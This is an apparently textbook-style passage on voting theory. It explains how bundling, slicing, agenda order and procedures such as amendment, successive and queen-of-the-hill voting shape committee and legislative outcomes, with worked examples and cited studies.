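| Project | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +5 | −2 | −2 | +1 |
| B | −2 | +5 | −2 | +1 |
| C | −2 | −2 | +5 | +1 |
| All three | +1 | +1 | +1 | +3 |

In separate votes, each project fails by 2 to 1. As a bundle they pass by 3 to 0 and everyone gains.

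These voters have separable preferences, so separability does not guarantee that separate votes work well. According to *Trouble in Direct Democracy*, it guarantees only that separate votes select the Condorcet winner if there is one. There is none here because the majority preferences form a cycle: approving all three projects beats rejecting all three, approving only A and B beats approving all three, approving only A beats approving A and B, and rejecting all three beats approving only A.

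If the benefit is 3 instead of 5, each project lowers the group's total by 1. A bundle of all three leaves every voter 1 worse off, so it fails. But a bundle of only A and B passes by 2 to 1, because voters 1 and 2 each gain 1 while voter 3 loses 4. It passes even though it lowers the total by 2 and neither project could have passed alone.

Câmara and Eguia (2017), in *Slicing and Bundling*, use these reduced numbers to show how a proposer can pass all three projects. She splits each project in half and writes three bills: half of A with half of B, the other half of A with half of C, and the remaining halves of B and C. Under each bill, two voters gain 0.5 and the third loses 2, so it passes 2 to 1. Across the three bills, every voter gains 0.5 twice and loses 2 once, ending up 1 worse off than if nothing had passed.

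The voters in this model know that all three bills are coming, but that does not help them. Each bill affects a voter in the same way whether or not the other bills pass, so the two voters who gain from it have no reason to reject it. The voters would need a binding agreement to reject all three.

Câmara and Eguia prove a more general result for cases where the proposer's whole programme would fail as one bill but part of it could pass. Under majority rule, if she can divide policies however she likes, her best set of bills leaves a majority of voters no better off than under the status quo. If a majority still gained, she could add more of what they dislike without losing their votes.

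They suggest allowing only one bill, and prove that this leaves every voter at least as well off if all voters rank the policies in the same order. Voters 1, 2 and 3 rank them differently, and the limit would hurt Voter 3. The proposer's best single bill contains all of A, all of B and half of C. Voters 1 and 2 break even, and the model assumes that voters who break even vote yes. Voter 3 loses 2.5, compared with only 1 under the three sliced bills.

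The model also assumes that the proposer can divide policies freely. That is realistic for a budget, less so for a ban.

### Finding a bundle that will pass

Researchers writing in The New York Times (2025) used 2020 data on Americans' views about 11 issues, including immigration, assault weapons and a universal basic income, to examine every way a congressional committee could bundle the issues. They found that a committee could defeat the majority on most of the issues through its choice of bundles. Because there are 678,570 ways to divide 11 issues into groups, this is evidence of what a determined and well-informed committee could do, rather than of what committees usually do.

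Alon, Bredereck and colleagues (2013), in *How to Put Through Your Agenda in Collective Binary Decisions*, assume that a voter accepts a bundle if he supports more than half of its proposals.

| Voter | Proposal 1 | Proposal 2 | Proposal 3 | Proposal 4 | Proposal 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

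Proposals 4 and 5 have two supporters each, so neither has a majority. A leader who wants both can bundle them with proposal 1, and voters 1, 2 and 3 will accept. Three of the four voters support proposal 2, but if she adds it, the bundle fails because voters 3 and 4 now support only half of it. If she then adds proposal 3, all four accept.

A leader therefore cannot rely on adding popular proposals until a bundle passes. Alon and colleagues prove that finding a suitable bundle is NP-hard in general, though manageable when there are few proposals or few voters. As with deleting options from a ballot, learning what people want is harder for the leader than the computation. Real voters may also reject a bundle of ten proposals because they strongly oppose one, even if they like the other nine.

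### Do bigger packages win more votes?

Hessami (2016), in *How do voters react to complex choices in a direct democracy?*, counted the separate subjects in 153 proposals that the Swiss voted on between 1978 and 2010. Each proposal had between one and twelve. After controlling for differences such as policy area and parliament's recommendation, she found that the yes vote was highest at about seven subjects. In her preferred estimates, the yes vote rises by about 13 percentage points between one subject and seven, then falls by about 8 between seven and twelve.

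Surveys after the votes suggest why. Proposals with more subjects attracted more varied supporters, as a bundler would hope. But people also found it harder to work out how a complicated proposal would affect them, which made them more likely to vote no. In 1987, a health insurance law with twelve subjects got only 28.7 per cent of the vote.

The rise is better supported than the fall because only 17 of the 153 proposals had more than seven subjects. Politicians also consider a proposal's chances of passing when they decide what to include, although Hessami argues that this would hide an effect of complexity rather than create one. Her data cannot show how often a measure passed as part of a package but would have failed alone, because the Swiss never voted on the parts separately.

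### Limiting each vote to one subject

A single-subject rule requires every bill or ballot measure to cover only one subject. With the reduced benefits, such a rule would block the harmful bundle of A and B. It would also defeat slicing, because any slice of a single project still fails by 2 to 1. But with the original benefits, it would block the bundle that made everyone better off.

Legislators might then trade votes instead, with voter 1 supporting B in return for voter 2's support for A. Casella and Macé (2020) reviewed the research in *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?* and found that such trading is typically inefficient. The results were more encouraging for systems that let people move their own votes from one decision to another to put more weight on what matters most to them.

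A single-subject rule also depends on how someone defines a subject. A clerk could treat a park and a library as two subjects, combine them as "leisure", or divide the park into land, a playground and a car park. Ropponen, in a thesis on agendas and strategic voting, notes that real issues are often intertwined and that it is unclear which topics count as single issues. Hessami separated topics using the bullet points and subheadings in official information booklets, a method she calls far from perfect. Officials who enforce a single-subject rule face the same difficulty, and can use the ambiguity to strike down proposals they dislike.

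Massachusetts requires the parts of a petition to be related or mutually dependent, which are two different tests. Almost any two proposals are related in some way. Mutual dependence is a more useful test if it means that many people would change their answer to one question once they knew the answer to the other. The flatmates' purchases pass that test and should be voted on together. Projects A, B and C fail it, so a body that applied it would vote on them separately, even in the case where bundling would have helped.

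### Voting on every package

If issues depend on each other, the body can put all the packages on the ballot. Brams and colleagues suggest letting people approve as many packages as they like, or rank them under the Borda count. If the flatmates ranked their eight packages, with seven points for first place and none for last, the package of the grill and the internet would win with 19 points. The other two-item packages would get 18 and 17. If each flatmate could name only one package, three packages would tie with one vote each.

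Brams and colleagues think that ranking becomes a burden beyond about eight packages, the number that three yes-or-no issues produce. Packages also tend to resemble each other, so a ballot that allows only one choice would split votes between similar packages. If Los Angeles County had used plurality rule to choose among packages of the three environmental bonds, and people had voted for the combination they actually marked, yes to all three would have won with 26 per cent of the vote.

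### Deciding linked issues one after another

The group can instead settle some issues and announce the results before voting on the rest. Each vote divides the remaining packages in two. A flying club, for example, could narrow down its possible fleets one feature at a time.

If the flatmates vote on the grill and the football table first, both pass by 2 to 1. Nobody then wants a third purchase, so the internet fails by 3 to 0. The last vote is a majority choice between two packages, so if people vote sincerely, the final outcome beats at least one alternative and cannot be a Condorcet loser. Lacy and Niou say that sequential voting and vote trading both give this protection, and they think these methods are easier to use in legislatures than in referendums.

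However, whoever chooses the last question here chooses the winner. The flatmates get Dave's favourite package if the internet comes last, Pete's if the football table does, and Mike's if the grill does.

Conitzer, Lang and Xia, in *How Hard Is It to Control Sequential Elections Via the Agenda?*, give a similar example with 30 voters, a swimming pool and a tennis court.

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Last choice |
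|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Pool only | Court only | Neither | Both |
| 10 | Court only | Pool only | Neither | Both |
| 10 | Both | Pool only | Court only | Neither |

Experiments suggest that people in this position vote optimistically, as if the other decision will go their way. If they vote on both questions at once, the pool and the court each pass by 20 to 10, and getting both is the worst result for 20 of them. If they vote on one question at a time, whichever project comes first passes and they then reject the other.

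The pool alone is the Condorcet winner, but a chair can defeat it by putting the court first. Voters who reasoned backwards would see that rejecting the court leads to the pool, so the 20 who prefer the pool alone to the court alone would vote the court down.

Conitzer and colleagues argue that a chair's control over the order of votes is less worrying than it looks, because finding the order that produces the chair's preferred result is usually a hard computational problem. This difficulty offers little protection when there are only a few issues, but the chair would also have to know how people would vote on each issue after every possible set of earlier results.

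Announcing a result early can also do harm if more than one issue remains. *Trouble in Direct Democracy* gives an example with three voters whose favourites are YNY, YYN and NYY. If they vote on all three issues at once, they choose YYY. If they settle the first issue before voting on the others, it passes, and the third voter now prefers YNN among the remaining packages. The other two voters disagree about the second and third issues, so his vote defeats both and produces YNN, which the other two like least of all.

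In *Aggregating Dependency Graphs into Voting Agendas in Multi-Issue Elections*, Airiau, Endriss and colleagues propose asking voters beforehand which of their answers depend on which others. If enough people say that their view of the library depends on the decision about the park, voters decide on the park first. If enough also say the reverse, voters decide on both in a single vote, with packages as the options.

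Someone must decide how many voters have to see two issues as linked before the body takes that link into account. A low threshold can produce packages too large to rank, while a high one makes more people vote on an issue before they know the result of another that affects their view. Suppose one voter's view of B depends on A, another's view of C depends on B, and a third's view of C depends on A. Only one of the three voters sees each link, so under a majority threshold the body may take the issues in any order. If it takes C, then B, then A, all three must vote on an issue before they know the result their view depends on.

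A contingent ballot avoids a second polling day. Voters mark whether to build the pool, whether to build the court if the pool passes, and whether to build the court if the pool fails. Two issues need three questions, but ten would need 1,023. Voters also still have to answer the first question without knowing how the later votes will turn out.

Voters could also see running totals and change their votes until a deadline. If Dave sees that the internet will pass whatever he does, he can drop the football table, and the flatmates get the Condorcet winner. But if Pete reacts first, they get the grill and the football table. *Trouble in Direct Democracy* reports that in computer simulations this method often did better than a single simultaneous vote and very rarely did worse, but that no referendum is known to have used it.

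### The US House in April 2024

On 20 April 2024 the US House of Representatives voted separately on aid to Ukraine, to Israel and to partners in the Indo-Pacific, including Taiwan. A fourth bill contained sanctions and would ban the video app TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it.

| Bill | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | 311 | 112 |
| Israel | 366 | 58 |
| Indo-Pacific | 385 | 34 |
| Sanctions and TikTok | 360 | 58 |

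Under a rule it had adopted the day before, the House then combined the four texts into one bill and sent it to the Senate without voting on the combined bill. The Senate passed it 79 to 18.

The parts passed with different majorities. Republicans, who controlled the House, opposed the aid to Ukraine by 112 to 101, but it passed because every Democrat who voted supported it. On the aid to Israel, 37 Democrats and 21 Republicans voted no. Members could oppose one part on the record without putting the others at risk.

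Meinke, a political scientist, studied earlier uses of such rules in the House. He found preliminary evidence that they help leaders build difficult coalitions, sometimes against most of their own party, while letting members take the positions that suit them. He also found that the majority used the rules for ordinary party-line and consensus bills, partly to confront the Senate with a specific package.

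The four totals do not prove that a majority of the House wanted the whole package. The no votes add up to 262, so if each had come from a different member, most of the House would have opposed some part of it. But many of the no votes probably came from the same members, and even the least popular part got 311 votes, so a single bill might well have passed too.

The packaging probably mattered more in the Senate, which had not voted on the separate TikTok bill that the House passed in March. In April the TikTok measure reached the Senate attached to about $95 billion of spending, mostly foreign aid, so a senator who objected to the measure could not vote against it without also voting against the aid.

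## Grouping and ordering options when the vote is taken in steps

The flatmates' purchases depended on which question came last. The same can happen whenever a group votes in steps, because each step divides the remaining options and discards some of them.

We can picture such an agenda as a tree. All the options start at the root, and each vote is a fork that divides the remaining options between two branches. An option can lie on both branches, in which case that vote cannot eliminate it. The majority chooses a branch at every fork until one option is left.

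### A banquet in two votes

The lawyer Levine and the economist Plott, who analysed agendas in this way, used the example of a banquet. The food can be French or Mexican and the dress formal or informal, so there are four possible banquets. The rankings below, for a group of nine, are invented.

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | French, informal | Mexican, informal | Mexican, formal | French, formal |
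| 3 | Mexican, formal | French, informal | Mexican, informal | French, formal |
| 2 | Mexican, informal | French, informal | Mexican, formal | French, formal |

Suppose everyone votes for the side that contains their favourite. If the group votes on food first, Mexican wins by 5 to 4, and informal dress then wins by 6 to 3. If it votes on dress first, informal wins by 6 to 3, and French food then wins by 7 to 2.

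The informal French banquet is the Condorcet winner. It beats the informal Mexican one by 7 to 2, the formal Mexican one by 6 to 3 and the formal French one by 9 to 0. It loses when members vote on food first, because five of the nine members have a Mexican favourite. Those five disagree about dress, and each of them prefers the informal French banquet to the other Mexican one, but the vote on food counts them all in favour of Mexican.

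### Three ways to vote for a group of options

A member who votes on the food has to compare two pairs of banquets, and there is no obvious way to do so. Levine and Plott considered three rules. A member can vote for the pair that contains their favourite, vote against the pair that contains their least favourite, or vote for the pair with the higher average value.

Suppose a member values the formal French banquet at 10, the informal French at 0, the formal Mexican at 7 and the informal Mexican at 6. She votes for French food under the first rule and Mexican under the second. She also votes for Mexican under the third, because the Mexican banquets average 6.5 and the French ones 5. If she valued the Mexican banquets at 4 and 3 instead, their average would be 3.5 and she would vote for French under the third rule, although her ranking of the four banquets would be the same. Someone designing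 an agenda therefore needs to know how strongly members feel and which rule they follow, as well as how they rank the options.

Some agendas produce the same result under more than one rule. All nine members in the table rank the formal French banquet last. If they all vote against the group that contains it, Mexican food wins by 9 to 0 when food comes first, and informal dress wins by 9 to 0 when dress comes first. Each agenda then leads to the same final result as before.

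None of the three rules accounts for how other people will vote later. A member who supports French food because she wants a formal French dinner may find that everyone else wants an informal one.

### The flying club

Levine and Plott tried out their ideas on a real decision. They belonged to a large flying club that had to choose the size and composition of its fleet. In *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), they explain that earlier discussions had cut the possible fleets from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred, about which members still disagreed strongly. The club was to meet once and decide by majority vote. Levine and Plott could help shape the agenda, so they ordered the questions to favour the kind of fleet they wanted.

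Under the agenda, members voted on the fleet one feature at a time. The chairman tried to bring motions that did not fit the agenda, but they were blocked. The club ended up with a fleet that was not the Condorcet winner, so most members would have chosen a particular alternative over it in a direct vote.

The order of questions prevented that comparison. A member who disliked the emerging fleet could not propose a complete alternative, because the meeting had already settled some of the fleet's features. But the case is weak evidence of how much the agenda mattered, since the club met only once and nobody knows what it would have chosen under a different agenda.

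### Testing agendas in the laboratory

Levine and Plott used experiments to keep preferences fixed while changing the agenda. They had 21 people choose one of five options by majority vote. Each person was paid an amount that depended on which option won, so the experimenters knew everyone's preferences and could work out which agenda should lead to which result.

They tested four agendas, and three produced the intended option. In the fourth test, the participants held a straw vote, an unofficial count that showed them what others wanted, and then chose a different option.

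The straw vote may have shown people which options had a chance in the later rounds, so that they could vote strategically instead of relying on simple rules about favourites and averages. If so, the agenda worked only while people did not know each other's preferences. Alternatively, the model may have been wrong about how people vote, or this agenda may have depended on a few votes that could easily have gone the other way. A single failure is not enough to tell which explanation is right. Repeating the fourth agenda with and without a straw vote would have been a better test.

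Levine and Plott wrote that controlling the agenda appeared to be enough to control a group's decision "within a range of circumstances", but that they did not yet know the limits of that range.

Their work is also open to an ethical objection, because they used their knowledge to steer a meeting of people who trusted them to organise it. In their defence, the club needed some order of questions, and any order would have favoured some fleets over others. An agenda written by someone who didn't know the theory might have distorted the result just as much. That is a good reason to study agendas, but a weaker excuse for designing one in secret, because the club could have judged the order for itself if the designers had explained which fleets it favoured.

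### One committee, two parliamentary procedures

*Parliamentary Voting Procedures* (2015) notes that many parliaments use either amendment voting, which compares options two at a time and eliminates the loser, or successive voting, which takes options one at a time until one wins a majority. In 1991, Germany's parliament voted on proposals in turn to choose between Bonn and Berlin.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cleo, whose preferences formed a majority cycle over A, B and C, now have a fourth option, D.

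| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | D | A | B | C |
| Ben | B | C | D | A |
| Cleo | C | D | A | B |

As before, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 2 to 1. C also beats D by 2 to 1, D beats B by 2 to 1, and all three members prefer D to A.

If the order is A, B, C, D, amendment voting and successive voting both elect C. Under amendment voting with sincere members, A beats B, C beats A, and C beats D. Under successive voting, A gets no votes because it is nobody's favourite, B gets only Ben's vote, and C then beats D.

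If the members reason backwards, amendment voting still elects C. Both A and B would lose to D in the last vote, so the second vote is really between C and D, and C wins it.

Under successive voting, A passes even though all three members would rather have D. Everyone can foresee that C would beat D in the final vote, so rejecting B would lead to C. A majority prefers B to C, so rejecting A would lead to B. Ann and Cleo prefer A to B, so they vote for A in the first vote and it passes.

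In *Sequential voting and agenda manipulation*, Barberà and Gerber (2017) use these rankings, with different labels, to compare the two procedures. They show that if everyone votes strategically, successive voting gives a chair more power, because any option that can win in some order under amendment voting can also win in some order under successive voting, but the reverse is not true. Yang credits the original result to Duncan Black and Nicholas Miller, and Barberà and Gerber extend it from simple majorities to any threshold.

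Under amendment voting, the chair can still choose between several outcomes, as the table shows.

| Order of the options | Winner if members vote sincerely | Winner if members vote strategically |
|---|---|---|
| D, C, B, A | A | C |
| C, D, A, B | B | D |
| D, A, B, C | C | B |
| C, B, A, D | D | C |

A chair facing sincere members can get any of the four options. If the members vote strategically, she can get B, C or D, but no order elects A. She also has to order the options differently, because each sincere winner in the table comes last in its order, and strategic members can defeat an option that comes last. Barberà and Gerber prove that if some order makes an option win under strategic voting, then some order with that option first does too. For example, B wins if the order is B, A, D, C.

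### What happens to a Condorcet winner

A Condorcet winner wins under amendment voting regardless of the order in which options are put to the vote, even if everybody votes sincerely. Once it enters the contest, it beats every option it meets.

It has no such protection when it faces a group of options. If the banquet's planners used successive voting and considered the informal French banquet first, only the four members who like it best would sincerely vote for it, and it would fail by 5 to 4. Successive voting pits each option against all those still to come, so supporters of the later options can combine against it even though they disagree on what should replace it.

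Strategic voters avoid this mistake on any agenda made up of two-way majority votes, provided that they know each other's preferences and the Condorcet winner is on the list. If the Condorcet winner reaches a final vote, it beats the other option. In the vote before that, everyone can foresee that one choice leads to the Condorcet winner and the other to an option that a majority likes less, so the majority picks the first. The same reasoning applies to every earlier vote.

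For the banquet, this means that a vote for French food is a vote for the informal French banquet, and a vote for Mexican food is a vote for the informal Mexican one. French food wins 7 to 2, even though five members' favourite option is a Mexican banquet.

This requires voters to predict the result of every later vote for each possible answer to the current question. Nine friends choosing among four dinners might manage it, but the flying club had a few hundred possible fleets.

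Barberà and Gerber also show that, with strategic voters, the order is irrelevant only if there is a Condorcet winner. They find that the order is irrelevant most often under simple majority rule, which is an argument against requiring larger majorities in a step-by-step vote. But when the order does matter, no single threshold always leaves the chair with the least choice of outcome.

### McKelvey's theorem

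Richard McKelvey's *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (1976) examines how far a chair can lead sincere voters when there is no Condorcet winner. In the model, policies are points in a space with two or more dimensions, such as spending on schools and spending on roads, and each voter prefers policies closer to their ideal point. McKelvey proved that unless some policy can survive a majority vote against every other, a chair can get from any policy to any other through a series of majority votes.

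The chair has to know everyone's preferences and be able to make as many proposals as she likes. The voters have to treat each vote as if it were the last. An unbeatable policy is rare in two dimensions because it requires voters' ideal points to balance each other around it. With three voters, it exists only if their ideal points lie on a line.

Dividing money is a simple example of such a path, although it is not McKelvey's own model. Suppose three members are dividing 12 million between their districts, starting from an equal split, and each cares only about their own share.

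| Vote | Current split | Proposed split | Members in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 4, 4 | 7, 0, 5 | 1 and 3 |
| 2 | 7, 0, 5 | 10, 1, 1 | 1 and 2 |
| 3 | 10, 1, 1 | 3, 3, 3 | 2 and 3 |

Each member votes for two of the three proposals, and each proposal passes by 2 to 1. But by the end every member has lost a million, and 3 million is left unspent.

In *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, McKelvey (1979) dropped the assumption about distance and showed that a majority path connects almost any two points under much weaker conditions. Preferences must vary smoothly enough to be represented by a continuous measure of satisfaction, and no two voters may have the same preferences over any small region. As in the example, the path can lead to policies that everybody likes less than some alternative.

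The theorem shows that a path exists, but not that a real chair could find it or that members would sit through it.

### How far strategic voters can be led

If the three members know the whole list of proposals in advance and vote strategically, the chair's plan fails. They can see that accepting 10, 1, 1 in the second vote would lead to 3, 3, 3 in the third. Members 1 and 3 do better by keeping 7, 0, 5, so they reject 10, 1, 1. The group ends up with 7, 0, 5, which is still unfair to member 2 but wastes nothing.

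If the list contains only the first two proposals, the members keep the equal split. Member 3 would gain a million from 7, 0, 5, but can foresee that 10, 1, 1 would replace it, and so votes against the first proposal.

Banks (1985), in *Sophisticated voting outcomes and agenda control*, worked out exactly which options can win under amendment voting when everyone votes strategically. An option can win in some order if it is at the top of a chain in which each option beats all those further down, and no option outside the chain beats everything in it. These options are now called the Banks set.

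In Ann, Ben and Cleo's committee, B can win because of the chain B, C. A and D each beat B but lose to C, so no option beats both B and C. If the chair puts C last, the members can see that replacing B with A or D would only lead to C winning. A cannot win in any order, because the only chain that starts with A and contains another option is A, B, and D beats both.

The test also rules out any option that everyone ranks below some other option on the list. If everybody prefers D to A, then D beats everything that A beats, so it beats any chain with A at the top. Strategic members who use amendment voting can't end up with a result like 3, 3, 3 if 4, 4, 4 is on the list. Successive voting doesn't guarantee this, as the committee's choice of A showed.

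The chair can still influence the result when voters think ahead. Banks proved that if there is no Condorcet winner, at least three options can win, depending on the voting order.

A group can get similar protection without foresight if it remembers its earlier decisions. Miller, Grofman and Feld, in *Cycle avoiding trajectories*, describe sincere voting with memory and strategic voting with foresight as mirror images. Suppose the people dividing the money refused to adopt any proposal that would lose to an earlier split. They would accept 7, 0, 5 and then reject 10, 1, 1, which would lose to the original equal split.

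Giving members a say over the agenda may also help. In *Equilibrium Agenda Formation*, Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton (2001) treat the agenda as the result of members' strategic choices and find that amendment voting then leads to the Banks set, a much narrower prediction than McKelvey's.

Even when voters are sincere, a chair can lead them toward the centre of opinion more easily than away from it. Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control*, locate this centre with the yolk. In two dimensions, the yolk is the smallest circle that touches every line with no more than half of the voters' ideal points on either side. Each majority vote can move policy away from the centre of the yolk by at most twice the yolk's radius. If the radius is 1 and policy starts at the centre, a chair needs at least ten votes to move it 20 units away, but a single vote can bring it back. Feld and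 colleagues therefore expect most realistic agendas to end near the centre.

### The disadvantage of coming last

These limits apply to amendment voting, but many legislatures use more complicated procedures. Ordeshook and Schwartz argued in *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* (1987) that agendas in the US Congress often take other forms, and that a chair who can use every form parliamentary practice allows has more influence, even when voters are strategic.

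Horan studied a broad class that he calls simple agendas. In a simple agenda, the next question depends only on which options are left, regardless of how the group got there. Also, once a vote has put some options at risk, the group settles that contest before it turns to options that were not at risk.

Two incompatible amendments to a bill in Congress produce an agenda of this kind. Members vote on the first amendment and, if it fails, on the second. They then choose between the resulting bill and the status quo. The Swiss parliament votes first between the two most similar competing amendments, then between the winner and the next most similar. An assembly that votes on new bylaws one by one also uses a simple agenda, as did the banquet's planners.

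Horan found that when people vote strategically under the amendment procedure, the last option on the list can win only if it is the Condorcet winner. Under the successive procedure, the same is true of each of the last two options. If the order is A, B, C, D, then Ann's favourite, D, cannot win under either procedure, because it loses to C.

Legislatures often put the status quo last, so that it faces only one vote. When members vote strategically, this order works against the status quo, though it may seem to protect it. If a majority prefers any other option on the list to the status quo, the status quo will lose. For instance, suppose a majority prefers the status quo to a bill but prefers an amended bill to the status quo. A vote against the amendment is then in effect a vote for the status quo, so the amendment passes.

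No agenda can treat more than two options equally, but some agendas spread the disadvantage more evenly than others. In the banquet's agenda, each of the four options appears at the end of only one path, and none has to be a Condorcet winner to win.

Horan shows that under strategic voting, removing an option that loses to every other option never changes the outcome. By contrast, in the three-way count in Pliny's Senate, the death penalty would have lost to either other sentence, yet removing it changed the winner. Horan also shows that on a simple agenda, a voter coming to like the winning option more cannot make it lose, but gives an example of a more irregular agenda, with five options, where this does happen.

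### Proposing as the vote goes along

The discussion so far has assumed that the chair must announce the whole list before voting starts. But many chairs can wait for the result of one vote before deciding what to propose next. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, call this real-time agenda control and find that it can make a chair almost a dictator over strategic voters.

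Their main example uses Ann, Ben and Cleo's rankings. D is the policy in force, and the chair, who has no vote, prefers A, then B, then C, then D. If she must announce her proposals in advance, the best she can get is B, by proposing B first and C second. D would beat B in a two-way vote, but members can see that keeping D would lead to C, and a majority prefers B to C.

Now suppose she has three votes and can choose each proposal as she goes. She proposes C, then B, then A, and all three pass. The reasoning starts from the last vote, where she will propose the option she likes best among those that beat the policy then in force. If that policy is D, she gets C; if it is C, she gets B; and if it is B, she gets A.

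| Vote | Proposal against current policy | Final result if it passes | Final result if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C against D | A | B |
| 2 | B against C | A | B |
| 3 | A against B | A | B |

Each vote is in effect a choice between A and B, so Ann and Cleo support the chair every time. In the first vote, Ann votes for C, the option she likes least, against D, her favourite, because she knows that D will be eliminated whatever she does and that helping C now will get her A instead of B. All three members would still rather have kept D.

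They could keep D if they could all promise to reject every proposal. But when the chair proposes C in the last vote, Ben and Cleo both prefer C to D, so they would break the promise.

The chair's power depends on a condition that Ali and colleagues call manipulability, which requires that for every policy except the chair's favourite, there is another that both she and a majority prefer. If this holds and there are enough rounds of voting, she gets her favourite whatever the starting point. With a finite list of options, one round fewer than the number of options is always enough.

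If the condition fails, flexibility can hurt the chair. Suppose that majorities prefer B to everything else, A to C, and C to D. If the chair could commit to proposing A and then C, she would get A, because members would know that keeping D leads to C. But if she is free to change her mind, members know that she will propose B if D survives, because she prefers B to C. A majority therefore rejects A and waits for B.

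Ali and colleagues show that manipulability holds when a group is dividing money, and that three votes are then enough under majority rule. In the standard model with ideal points, it almost always holds if there are at least three dimensions. A chair facing a dispute over one or two issues can therefore gain by adding another, even one that seemed settled, or by attaching local spending. This gives her a reason to bundle items whether or not the added ones are popular.

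The chair's power also depends on whether there is a deadline. The model assumes a fixed number of votes, as when a legislature must agree a budget before the year ends. Other researchers have found that the chair has much less power if members can reopen a decision indefinitely. She does best with a moderate number of votes, and may want to invent a deadline if there isn't one.

In the model, she knows everyone's preferences and nobody else can make proposals. An assembly could weaken her by letting other members propose options. Making her publish a complete list would stop her from adapting, but a binding list sometimes helps her, as the case with B shows.

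### When members return favours

In theory, a chair who can only choose the order of unrelated proposals should have no power over selfish, strategic members. Fischbacher and Schudy tested this prediction in *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions* (2020).

In one experiment, committees of three voted on three proposals, any number of which could pass. Each proposal gave a different member six points and took two points from each of the other two. If all three passed, everyone would gain two points. But each proposal on its own would hurt a majority, and members could not talk to each other or make binding deals.

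Selfish members should reject every proposal. Nobody has a reason to support someone else's proposal in the third vote, because there is no chance to return the favour afterwards. Knowing this, members have no reason to do favours in the second vote either, or in the first. But if members return favours, one whose proposal comes later may support the first proposal in the hope of getting help in return. The member whose proposal comes first benefits most, because she receives support before she has to give any.

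In the experiment, 225 people each voted in 12 rounds with changing partners. In some sessions a computer set the order at random, and in others one member of each committee served as chair and chose it. Some committees saw how each member had voted, while others saw only the results.

Members traded votes, and early proposals benefited. Most chairs chose the order selfishly and gained by doing so, especially when individual votes were public. Members disadvantaged by the order supported the chair's proposal less often, mainly when votes were secret, but the drop was too small to deter chairs from favouring themselves.

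Committees with a chair also passed more proposals than those with a random order. Chairs repaid support more often than other members did, which may be why people tolerated their behaviour. Since each proposal added two points to the group's total, a self-interested chair could leave the committee as a whole better off. That would not be true if the proposals reduced the group's total.

### Splitting candidates into two first-round groups

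A chair can also divide the options into two groups, hold a contest within each, and then set the two winners against each other. Congress does something similar when it considers a bill and a substitute for it, each with its own amendments. Jeffrey Banks's *Equilibrium Outcomes in Two-Stage Amendment Procedures* (1989) analyses strategic voting under this arrangement.

De Santis, Di Crescenzo and Mustaro (2026), in *Strategic Partitioning and Manipulability in Two-Round Elections*, study a version with sincere voters. Everyone votes for one candidate in each of two groups, and the two winners meet in a final. All voters rank the candidates in the same circular order but start at different points. With ten candidates, one voter ranks them from 1 to 10, another ranks them from 2 to 10 and puts 1 last, and so on.

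Suppose there are ten voters, one for each starting point, and the organiser wants candidate 1 to win. She can use these groups.

| Group | Candidates | Votes in the first round |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 | 3, 1, 2, 2, 2 |
| B | 3, 5, 7, 9, 10 | 3, 2, 2, 2, 1 |

Candidate 1 wins group A, candidate 3 wins group B, and candidate 1 wins the final by 8 to 2. Yet nine of the ten voters prefer candidate 10 to candidate 1. The organiser kept the two apart by putting candidate 10 in group B, next to candidate 9, who takes most of the votes candidate 10 might have received. By shifting the groups around the circle, she can make any of the ten candidates win.

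The trick relies on a block of neighbouring candidates in each group. A larger block helps the organiser's candidate win the first round but makes the final closer. As the number of candidates grows, the best block size approaches one-fifth of the field, the same proportion as in the example.

The organiser does not need to know how many voters start at each point. De Santis and colleagues drew the starting points at random and had the organiser choose the groups without seeing those points. With 51 voters and 30 candidates, the organiser had a better than 91 per cent chance of being able to make any one of the 30 win just by changing the groups.

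De Santis and colleagues chose circular preferences as an extreme case and do not present them as realistic. If there were a Condorcet winner, it would win any final it reached, so an organiser who wanted to stop it would have to make it lose in the first round, for example by grouping it with similar candidates that would split its vote.

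## Choosing a winner when several rival options pass

Amendment and successive voting discard options as they go, so only one can remain. If people may vote yes on several rival options, more than one can pass, and the procedural body needs a rule for choosing between them. Different rules can produce different winners from the same votes.

### King of the hill and queen of the hill

Members of the US House of Representatives often want to replace the whole text of a bill with their own version, called a substitute. The House does not normally allow amendments to text it has already amended, so once one substitute passes, members cannot vote on another. The Rules Committee, which proposes the terms for debating each bill, can lift this restriction and let members vote on several substitutes in turn.

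The Congressional Research Service's *Queen-of-the-Hill Rules in the House of Representatives* (2015) describes two ways to choose a winner when several substitute amendments each get a majority. Under "king of the hill", the last one to pass wins. Under "queen of the hill", the one with the most votes wins.

Suppose all 435 members vote on three substitutes. X gets 230 votes, Y gets 225 and Z gets 218, the smallest possible majority.

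| Order of the votes | King of the hill | Queen of the hill |
|---|---|---|
| X, Y, Z | Z | X |
| Z, X, Y | Y | X |
| Y, Z, X | X | X |

Under king of the hill, the committee can get whichever substitute it likes by putting that one last. Members can also vote for a popular substitute early on, tell their constituents that they did, and rely on a later vote to replace it.

Under queen of the hill, the order of the votes doesn't affect the result if members vote the same way in any order, but the substitute with the most votes may not be the one most members want. The totals above could come from these four groups.

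| Members | Substitutes they vote for | Favourite |
|---|---|---|
| 218 | X, Y and Z | Z |
| 7 | X and Y | X |
| 5 | X | X |
| 205 | None | The original bill |

X wins under queen of the hill, although a majority of the House likes Z best. Z's supporters lose because they also vote for substitutes they like less. If 13 of them vote for Z alone, X drops to 217 votes and Y to 212, and only Z passes.

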